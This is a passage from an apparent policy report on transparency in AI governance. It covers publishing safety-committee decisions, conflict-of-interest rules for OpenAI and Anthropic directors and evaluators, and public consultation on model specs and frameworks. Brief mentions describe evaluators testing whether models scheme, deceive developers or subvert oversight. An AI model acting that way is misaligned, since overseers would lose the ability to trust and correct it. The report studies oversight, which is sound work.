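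In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) had reached the gloomier conclusion that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew about the transcripts. The two papers are compatible, since a committee can be better prepared and also more reluctant to argue. That reluctance might do more harm on a safety committee. A slightly wrong interest rate can be corrected at the next meeting, but the release of a dangerous model may be hard to undo, so one member's unusual worry matters a great deal.

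But the experiment tested verbatim transcripts, which are much more intrusive than disclosing decisions. The Federal Reserve now announces each decision the same day, naming anyone who voted against it and giving a short reason. It releases minutes three weeks later, mostly without names, and transcripts after five years. A safety committee could publish a similar announcement and never release transcripts. Its members could then speak freely in meetings and would have to defend only their conclusions.

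The comparison with interest-rate setters is limited in other ways. They have a large professional staff to help them prepare, while members of the SSC may have none. Outside economists can easily spot a weak argument because they can see much of the same data as the rate-setting committee, but a developer holds most of the evidence about its models. Members of a safety committee may also care more about the company's opinion of them than the public's, in which case publishing their votes could make them bolder.

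### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board already publishes reasoned decisions against the company that funds it. Meta set up the board in 2020 to review its choices about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the members are outside academics, lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Each full decision includes the facts, Meta's explanation, the rules the board applied and its reasons. When some members disagree, the decision also includes an explanation of the minority's view, without naming them.

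Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The board's wider policy recommendations are not binding. Meta can reject them, and often does, but it must respond publicly within sixty days and give its reasons. Safety frameworks lack this duty to respond.

By the board's count, Meta has implemented or reported progress on about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes unfinished work that Meta describes as progress. The board separates recommendations that Meta has shown it carried out by publishing information from those Meta only says it carried out. A log of a safety committee's conditions would need the same distinction.

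The board also depends on Meta for information. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and Meta declined to answer seven. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking program, two of its largest policy changes in years, without putting them to the board first. The board criticized the company for acting hastily, but only after the changes were in force.

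The comparison with AI safety is imperfect. The board rules on posts that anybody can read, and restoring one costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a flagship model could cost a developer a great deal of money. Still, the board shows that a corporate oversight body can publish its reasons and disagreements for years and continue to function. It also shows that reasoned decisions have limited value when the company can keep its biggest choices away from the board.

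### A minimal decision record

A useful record could fit on one page. The periods below are only suggestions, and a committee could reasonably choose others.

| Entry | Published within 30 days | Delayed or redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Date, and whether the committee approved, set conditions, delayed, refused or asked for more evidence | Nothing |
| Model | A code name, and whether the plan was public release or internal use | The product name, until launch or for six months at most |
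| Rule | The framework version and threshold, or a statement that the committee went beyond them | Nothing |
| Evidence | Titles and dates of the test reports, and the names of outside assessors | Results that would help an attacker, until the company fixes the problem |
| Reasons | A paragraph on the main risk and why the committee found it acceptable or not | Technical detail |
| Disagreement | The vote, any recusals, and the substance of each dissent | Dissenters' names, for several years if they wish |
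| Follow-up | What the company did, and when the committee was satisfied | Security details |

An entry might read: "On 3 March the committee delayed Model C by three weeks because tests of its safeguards against biological misuse were incomplete. One member favored release with closer monitoring. The company finished the tests on 20 March, and the committee approved release on 24 March." This would reveal little to an attacker, but it would let a journalist see that the committee had acted and later ask whether the system card described the finished tests.

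The entry for requests for more evidence matters because, according to Kolter, the SSC most often slows a release by making such requests. The six-month limit on hiding a product's name matters because a company could otherwise keep a refused model secret forever by never launching it, and refusals are the decisions outsiders most need to see.

The committee should also publish the number of matters it considered each quarter, even if it is zero. If it listed only delays, a quarter with no delays would be as hard to interpret as a year without reports from the hypothetical developer Birch. Readers could also compare Kolter's two delays with the total number of matters considered.

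OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors, the outside evaluators it began admitting in November 2026, include a section on publication and responsible disclosure periods, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI could use a similar procedure to publish its own committee's records after a delay.

The committee should write the record, since the company has an interest in how its refusals are described. The Attorney General could receive each full entry immediately, and the public could receive a redacted version. This would fill the empty last row in the table of the MOU's duties, and OpenAI could agree to it now, without a new law.

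## Conflict-of-interest rules for board members and outside assessors

If a safety committee's record showed that one member had stepped aside from a vote, readers would want to know why, and whether anyone else should have done the same. To judge this, they would need the committee's conflict-of-interest rule, which sets out the interests people must declare, the interests that disqualify them from a decision, and who makes that judgment.

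In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's health. Under this widely used definition, a person can have a conflict without acting badly. Rules based on it are practical because outsiders can sometimes find out what a director owns, but almost never why she voted as she did.

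### Declaring an interest, stepping aside, staying out of the post

Suppose a director of an AI developer also runs a bank that is building its customer service on the developer's next model. A weak rule would require her to disclose this tie to the other directors but still let her vote on the model's release. A stricter rule would require recusal, meaning she would leave the room while the others decide. The strictest rule would bar anyone with such a tie from the safety committee.

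Declaring a conflict of interest does not remove any bias it causes. Recusal works well for an occasional conflict, but a director whose business depends on every release would miss most of the important meetings. Barring people with conflicts from the post shrinks a pool of candidates that is already small, because few people understand frontier AI well enough to oversee it.

A company can publish its conflict-of-interest rule without publishing what people declare under it. For example, it could post a policy requiring directors to declare any holding above $10,000 but keep the declarations confidential. Readers would then know the rule but could not apply it to any particular director. British members of Parliament have both a public code of conduct and a public register of their financial interests, so a journalist can check a member's declared interests against the code.

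A declaration of interest can also be useful without any published rule, because it lets readers decide how much the interest matters. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article, ends with a disclosure that the magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.

### OpenAI's directors

The California Attorney General's signed memorandum with OpenAI requires the company to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. It doesn't define "robust" or require OpenAI to publish either the policies or the directors' declarations. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the details as of September 2026.

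The MOU also requires most directors of the for-profit company (the "PBC") to be independent. They cannot be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board". The board therefore decides which of its own members are independent.

The New York Stock Exchange also leaves the final judgment on a director's independence to the listed company's board, but unlike the MOU, it sets limits that the board cannot waive. For example, a director who works for a customer is not independent if the customer's payments to the company in any of the last three years exceeded the greater of $1 million or 2 percent of the customer's revenue.

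Critics have named six directors whose outside business may affect their judgment. The table follows Not For Private Gain's list.

| Director | Outside tie, according to the critics |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion |
| Bret Taylor, chair | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
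| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Leads Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Leads BNY, an OpenAI customer |

Vélez and Vince joined in July 2026, and OpenAI features both their companies as customers on its website. The stock exchange's rule might not disqualify either of them. BNY's revenue was about $18.6 billion in 2024, so it could pay OpenAI roughly $370 million a year before Vince failed the 2 percent test. A customer's interests are also mixed, since a bank wants the next model to arrive on time but also wants it not to break into other companies' systems.

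Ownership is a stronger tie. *OpenAI Report Card* alleges a pattern of "self-dealing" and cites, as an example, a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the MOU. According to the campaign, Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally hold Cerebras equity, and Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI total more than $2 billion.

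The stakes show a conflict of interest but don't establish self-dealing, which depends on whether the interested people stayed out of the decision and whether OpenAI got a fair price. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Altman's investments in 2024, Taylor answered that Altman had consistently followed the company's policies and been transparent about his investments. He may well be right, but readers haven't seen the policies, so they can't check whether Altman followed them.

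### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the for-profit company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, and Paul Christiano, whom OpenAI appointed on 9 September 2026. The MOU required OpenAI to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and the Delaware Department of Justice had set the same condition. OpenAI met it about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "the bare minimum", which is accurate in that OpenAI has exactly the required number of such directors.

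A parent organization often puts its own directors on a subsidiary's board because that is a simple way to control the subsidiary. The for-profit company also has the same formal mission as the nonprofit. Nine people serve on both boards, which causes trouble mainly when the two bodies have to deal with each other, for instance over the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, or over how many staff the company lends the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit has its own lawyers.

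The MOU's main remedy is annual training for directors who serve on both boards, meant to ensure that "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests". The for-profit company's chief compliance officer provides the training, with outside counsel. The MOU does not require directors to recuse themselves, so a director who has completed the training could still vote on a contract between the two organizations.

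The overlap extends to the safety committee. When OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee in September 2024, its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. All except Kolter sit on the company's board. The MOU keeps only the committee's chair off that board and doesn't require the second nonprofit-only director to join the committee.

Even if the nonprofit's and company's boards had no members in common, the nonprofit would still have a financial interest in the company. Not For Private Gain estimates that the nonprofit's stake is worth about $190 billion, so a long delay to a flagship model could shrink its endowment. Recusal can't solve this because the conflict affects every director. The MOU addresses it by instructing the company's directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions.

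A rule that excluded everyone with ties to a developer or an evaluator would exclude Christiano, along with many of the other people best able to tell whether a model is dangerous. He led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and later worked on AI safety for the American government. He also founded the research center where METR began, and METR is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Requiring each director to publish such ties would take very little effort and would also settle simple questions, such as whether a former employee still holds the company's shares.

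### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic chose the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors, in consultation with the company. This process prevents investors from installing a friendly trustee, but it also gives nobody outside the trust a way to remove a complacent one.

Two trustees left early on, and Anthropic gave each one's reason in a single sentence on its website. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organization RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for his government job. Those sentences were enough for a reader to see what each conflict was and how the trustee resolved it.

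The public knows the trustees' names and careers, and Anthropic says they have no financial stake in the company. That assurance doesn't cover less obvious interests, such as shares in a chip supplier, a job at a charity that depends on donations from Anthropic's investors, or hopes of working at Anthropic later.

Anthropic's planned share sale requires more disclosure about its directors. Under American securities rules, a company that registers shares for sale must identify the directors it considers independent and describe transactions above $120,000 in which a director, executive or large shareholder has a material interest. Like the rule on directors' departures, these rules don't clearly apply to the trustees. OpenAI would have to make the same disclosures about its for-profit directors if it went ahead with a listing, which would answer several of its critics' questions.

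### Auditors and embedded assessors

Outside evaluators also need independence rules, because a developer can reward or punish them. More than a hundred researchers and organization leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It asks that frontier AI companies not own, govern or do other significant business with the organizations that evaluate them, and that evaluators take no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest.

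Illinois will enforce a similar rule from 2028, when its ban on financial ties between developers and their auditors takes effect. According to National Law Review's summary, the act also requires auditors to have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models. But developers still choose their auditors, who will want to be rehired the next year. Any independence rules in California's two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, will protect the public only when a developer chooses an audit they cover.

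There is good evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects how truthfully the auditor reports. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Under the usual system, factories hired and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

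Because the experiment changed all of these things at once, it can't establish how much each contributed. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of particulates than one of a model's tendency to deceive its developer. Still, all of the factories' usual auditors would have complied with a rule that banned only shareholdings.

OpenAI's four embedded assessors, METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, work under terms that differ by organization. OpenAI's published protocol has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is a set time during which someone may not move between the company and its assessor, in either direction.

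Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes the nonprofit's terms in unusual detail. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for conflicts of interest.

Here the developer screens the assessor, the reverse of most independence rules. OpenAI has a legitimate reason, since it wouldn't want someone with shares in a rival reading its unreleased test results. But it could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. It could also report on rejected staff, giving only the number of rejections and the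 general grounds.

Disputes about access can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or straight to it. If the SSC's membership is still as announced in 2024, assessors who think OpenAI is obstructing their work would be appealing to a committee whose members, apart from the chair, mostly sit on the company's board.

The prospect of future work also creates pressure. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't settled the details. A harsh report in January might make those negotiations harder. Transluce has at least disclosed this plan, so readers can keep it in mind when they read the first report.

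Apollo Research has a different problem, which accountants call self-review. It has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing aims their developers don't intend. In the pilot it will assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting oversight. Apollo may find it awkward to report that methods it helped test have failed, although its staff also know where to look because of the earlier work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes that work openly and calls the right to explain the limits of its access "an essential part" of the agreement.

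thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell, which suggests that money is not its main motive. But thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers debug training. Any serious conflict-of-interest rule would require assessors to declare takeover approaches, including those they turned down.

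OpenAI responded to general criticism of the program by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (quoted in Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Evaluators have their own standard for independent assessments, AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use it to document its working conditions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps. He says its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it is too lenient about family and friends. In his hypothetical example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and founds an evaluator with money from the charity of the company's investor. While he is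 evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

A cooling-off period would deal with the job offer, and a rule covering close relatives would deal with the shares. The charity is harder to deal with, because an evaluator that refused money from developers and from everyone who had grown rich by investing in them would have few large donors left. It would probably need public money, or money from a levy on developers that somebody else distributed. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Until public or levy funding exists, evaluators could at least publish their large donors' AI holdings.

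### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Most of these proposals rely on disclosure, but disclosing a conflict can backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) with an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who could examine the jar closely, sent them suggested values.

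Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some estimators about this incentive.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess by the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

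Advisers inflated their figures by $4.00 more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators discounted the advice more heavily, going about $6.00 below it instead of about $3.35, but the extra $2.67 did not offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure left the estimators worse off and the advisers better off. Advisers may have exaggerated more to counter the discount they expected, or because they felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

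Directors work together for years, so a director who exaggerated at every meeting would lose her colleagues' trust. But she may find it easier to argue for a release after declaring her interest, because she feels she has done her duty. Her colleagues may not know how far to discount what she says.

In experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people could feel more pressure to follow advice after the adviser disclosed a conflict, even though they trusted the advice less, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Sah and Loewenstein also found, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict tended to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. A developer could apply both findings by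 having an outside secretary publish directors' interests every year. The disclosure would then come from a third party, and a director who knew it was coming might sell any conflicting shares first.

Committees of outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by voting on whether to recommend drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 of these committees' meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a financial conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but only 1 percent of committee members stepped aside. The link between conflicts and votes was weak, and excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the result of any vote studied.

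Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined a longer period, 1997 to 2011, and separated different kinds of ties. A typical member had about a 52 percent chance of voting for the drug. The chance was 63 percent for members with financial ties only to the company that made it, and 76 percent for those who had served on that company's advisory board and no competitor's. Members with ties to several competing companies did not show this tendency. Companies may hire experts who already like their products, so the ties didn't necessarily cause the votes.

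If the same pattern holds in AI, a director who does business with several developers may be less worrying than one who depends on OpenAI alone. D'Angelo's Poe, for instance, also offers models from OpenAI's competitors. More important, both studies were possible only because the FDA published members' declarations and votes. Nobody could do a similar study of OpenAI's committee, because the public has neither.

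There is a US precedent for publishing a conflict rule without declarations of interest. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its board had set aside the company's code of ethics so that the chief financial officer could run partnerships that traded with Enron. Congress responded with section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a listed company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers, explain why if it does not, and promptly report changes and waivers. The securities regulator extended the rule to chief executives and required companies to make their codes public.

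Companies still write the codes. Usha Rodrigues and Mike Stegemoller, in *Placebo Ethics* (2010), compared the waivers companies reported with the dealings between companies and their insiders disclosed in later filings. Companies seldom reported a waiver even when such dealings had occurred. A company doesn't need a waiver if its code allows any transaction the board approves. A law that only required AI developers to publish "robust" conflict policies would probably produce similar codes.

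### Rules an outsider could verify

An outsider can check a rule about seats, jobs or dates much more easily than a rule about judgment.

| Rule | What an outsider would need | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit has two directors who are not on the company's board | Both lists of directors | Yes |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | The board's test and each director's interests | Only that they are not employees |
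| OpenAI has "robust" conflict policies | The policies, and a record of who stepped aside | No |
| Directors on both boards attend annual training | An attendance record | No |
| Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company | Signed declarations that someone independent has checked | No |
| Illinois auditors have no financial conflicts | Ownership records and the audit report | Partly, from 2028 |
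| OpenAI does not pay Transluce | Transluce's accounts | Partly, through tax filings that appear late |
| Assessors observe a cooling-off period | The length of the period and dates of employment | Mostly, where careers are public |

Factual rules miss some interests, such as friendship or the hope of a job, and people can arrange their affairs to narrowly satisfy them. The stock exchange's rules combine a few fixed limits with a general judgment by the board. AI developers could copy that approach if their boards also had to publish the reasons for their judgments.

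OpenAI could start by publishing its existing conflict-of-interest policy, naming the directors it considers independent, and listing each director's holdings and business ties in broad dollar ranges. If the SSC also published its votes and recusals, readers could see whether D'Angelo had voted on a model that Quora planned to sell through Poe.

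## Public consultation by developers

Public consultation would let outsiders comment on decisions before a developer makes them, while published votes and conflict policies would let them judge those decisions afterward. No leading developer appears to have consulted the public on a safety framework before adopting it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have together asked roughly 5,000 people how chatbots and AI agents should behave, with few visible results.

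### What counts as consultation

A proper consultation has five steps. The developer announces it early enough for people to respond, and publishes a draft or a question it has not yet settled. It gives people enough information to comment usefully, such as the test results behind a proposed threshold. It then replies to the main comments and lets outsiders see what effect those comments had.

American federal agencies follow most of these steps because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final version. Courts also expect agencies to answer significant comments. They can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, but no court would review a developer's replies to comments on its framework.

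A genuine consultation can leave a draft unchanged because the draft was already good or the comments were weak. Outsiders can distinguish it from a sham only if the developer explains why it rejected the comments.

Opinion research differs from public consultation because it measures what people prefer without necessarily showing them a draft. Public relations starts after the developer has made its decision. In an expert review, the developer picks the specialists and usually hears them in private. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "consultation with internal and external experts" among the sources for its risk assessments, but this is expert review rather than public consultation.

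Experts sometimes review a company's text in public without being asked. After OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law in June 2026, outside experts annotated it in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A developer could invite experts to annotate a draft safety framework in the same way and respond to their notes.

### Safety frameworks arrive finished

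The state laws, the EU Code and the White House accord do not require developers to consult the public, and developers have not done so voluntarily. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* lists 18 December 2023 as the date OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework was both proposed and adopted. OpenAI (2026) also announced and published its Frontier Governance Framework on the same day.

xAI came closest. It published a framework marked as a draft in February 2025 and a finished version that August, so anyone could have written to the company in between. But it does not appear to have set a comment period or explained what it changed.

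It is hard to prove that no developer has ever held a public consultation. A smaller company, or one that publishes in Chinese or Korean, could have invited comments on a page few people saw. Companies may also show drafts privately to governments and researchers. Neither would be much of a public consultation, since most people would never have heard about it.

OpenAI had a good opportunity to consult the public in the autumn of 2026. It was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's August report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risks of a training run. OpenAI added that it was working on a framework to codify them. Outsiders could therefore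 read some of the company's thinking before it had settled the text. For a full consultation, OpenAI would also have to ask for comments by a set date and answer them.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, for instance when they should refuse a request. OpenAI shared a first draft in *Introducing the Model Spec* in May 2024 and opened a feedback form for about two weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Model Spec" aims to guide AI behavior* reported that the company wanted the public's input.

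When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February 2025, it wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it had "incorporated feedback from the first version". People who had filled in the feedback form could not tell from this what had happened to their comments. Even so, OpenAI had published a full draft, invited anyone to comment and then revised it, which is more than any leading developer seems to have done for a safety framework.

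OpenAI's next exercise was larger but less like a consultation. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, but did not read the Model Spec. Participants had to read English, though they could write their explanations in their own language.

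OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model each drafted changes to the Spec based on these disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

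OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording of one change OpenAI adopted, which clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the politician, party or topic. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same change and two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted models to tailor political content more closely to its audience, but OpenAI rejected this because of the danger of mass political targeting. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put this off until it had done more work on safeguards.

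OpenAI deserves credit for giving reasons when it disagreed with the participants. It also published their answers and a candid list of limitations. But it chose the prompts, and it never asked participants whether the changes it drafted reflected what they meant.

Public input also has the least effect on the rules closest to catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote that the higher a rule stood in the Model Spec's order of authority, the less likely it was to adopt a change to that rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rules at the top, which users and developers cannot override, include those meant to keep a model from contributing to catastrophes. This caution is reasonable because a company learns little about a biological attack from a survey about individual chats, but OpenAI could ask people about such risks directly.

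The main follow-up in 2026 was research on the same participants' preferences. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts, many of them written by participants. They then tested the criteria on 982 people, most of whom had taken part before. When the criteria favored one answer over another, people preferred that answer a little over 60 percent of the time.

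The criteria show why people disagree. For instance, some participants wanted the model to give both sides of the argument about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, while others wanted it to take a clear position. OpenAI released a full set of criteria that keeps such conflicts and a shorter set that keeps only highly rated, compatible criteria. Minority views mostly disappear from the shorter set, which Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge often reflects the group's dominant opinions.

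### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written set of principles called a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to find out what constitution the public would write. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that about 1,000 American adults took part, chosen to roughly match the population by age, gender, income and region.

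The researchers invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on Polis, an online platform where participants vote on short statements and add their own. Participants cast about 38,000 votes on some 1,100 statements. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution that overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

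Anthropic then trained a small model on the public's principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compares this model with one trained on the company's own principles, and reports that the public's model showed less social bias and performed about as well on other tests. This is a stronger result than a survey could give, because the researchers tested how the public's principles affected a working model.

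The experiment had a smaller effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic asked outside experts for feedback on the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, but did not repeat the public vote.

### Meta's community forums

Meta runs the most careful discussions of the three. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab hire polling firms to recruit a representative sample in each country and help participants with internet access and childcare. Participants read briefing materials, talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform with an AI moderator, and question experts. They answer the same survey before and after the discussion, so researchers can see whether it changed their minds.

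| Forum on AI | Countries | Participants | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | What principles should guide how generative AI deals with users? |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How should AI agents personalize their help and interact with users? |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How should people use AI agents, and where are they most valuable? |

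Stanford publishes the results of Meta's community forums, including a full report on the 2023 forum, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), Meta's governance director explained that the company shares the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them.

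It is much harder to find out what Meta did with the results. On its page about the forums, last updated in March 2026, Meta names one product change that came from them, an automatic muting tool for its virtual worlds, which followed a 2022 forum on harassment. It names none from the three forums on AI, though it says findings can take time to influence decisions. Meta has to answer its Oversight Board's recommendations within sixty days, but it has made no similar commitment to forum participants.

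According to Stanford FSI's own case for deliberation in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, people affected by a policy should be able to discuss its contents and "understand the reasons for its adoption". Meta's consultation may not meet this standard, because participants get a good discussion but may never learn why Meta adopts a policy.

Meta considers a topic suitable for a forum if it is significant, involves difficult tradeoffs, and affects more than one product. The question of when to withhold a dangerous model meets all three criteria, so Meta could take its safety framework to a forum under its existing rules. It already has the platform, recruiters and academic partner needed to run one.

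### How the European Union drafted its Code

The EU Code of Practice is the best example of public consultation on the subjects that safety frameworks cover. The European AI Office began with a written consultation in the summer of 2024, which drew about 430 responses. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations then joined the drafting, including developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and released the final Code in July 2025.

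Participants could compare successive drafts, and the chairs explained their main changes. The drafts did not attribute changes to particular comments, so it is hard to tell who influenced the text.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that developers had too much influence. They said the largest developers got dedicated workshops with the chairs. Most other participants attended large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered. The groups also pointed to changes that industry favored. For example, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every signatory had to assess to a list of optional ones.

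Developers' better access does not prove that they caused these changes. The AI Office also had a practical reason to talk to developers, who had to be able to carry out the Code and could refuse to sign it, as Meta did. Developers also did not get everything they wanted. Companies had objected to mandatory outside testing, but the final Code requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions.

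Developers comment on proposed American rules too. On 18 September 2026, California's governor ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful models. Anthropic proposed letting the state attorney general ask a court to suspend a dangerous model, while OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build and use emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). The emergency shutdown power in the November recommendations is closer to Anthropic's proposal than to OpenAI's, but others may have asked for the same thing.

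*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the governance proposals of five large developers and concludes that AI governance urgently needs to be more inclusive. The public has almost no say in developers' own rules, although developers already have a say in the government's.

### Whose comments count in American rulemaking

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analyzed almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation than the agency had proposed, then checked whether the final rule had moved in that direction. Rules tended to move in the direction that business commenters wanted. Other commenters had no comparable influence, and business influence was greater when businesses made up a larger share of commenters.

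The study covered fairly obscure rules that attracted few comments, so its findings might not apply to a well-known dispute. Businesses may also have persuaded agencies by giving them better information. Still, the readers most able to comment on a safety framework include rival developers and large customers, and both may prefer loose rules.

Many decisions are made before a draft is published. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did before a rule was proposed. A developer could similarly settle its framework in private talks with investors and customers, then hold a well-run comment period that changes only the wording.

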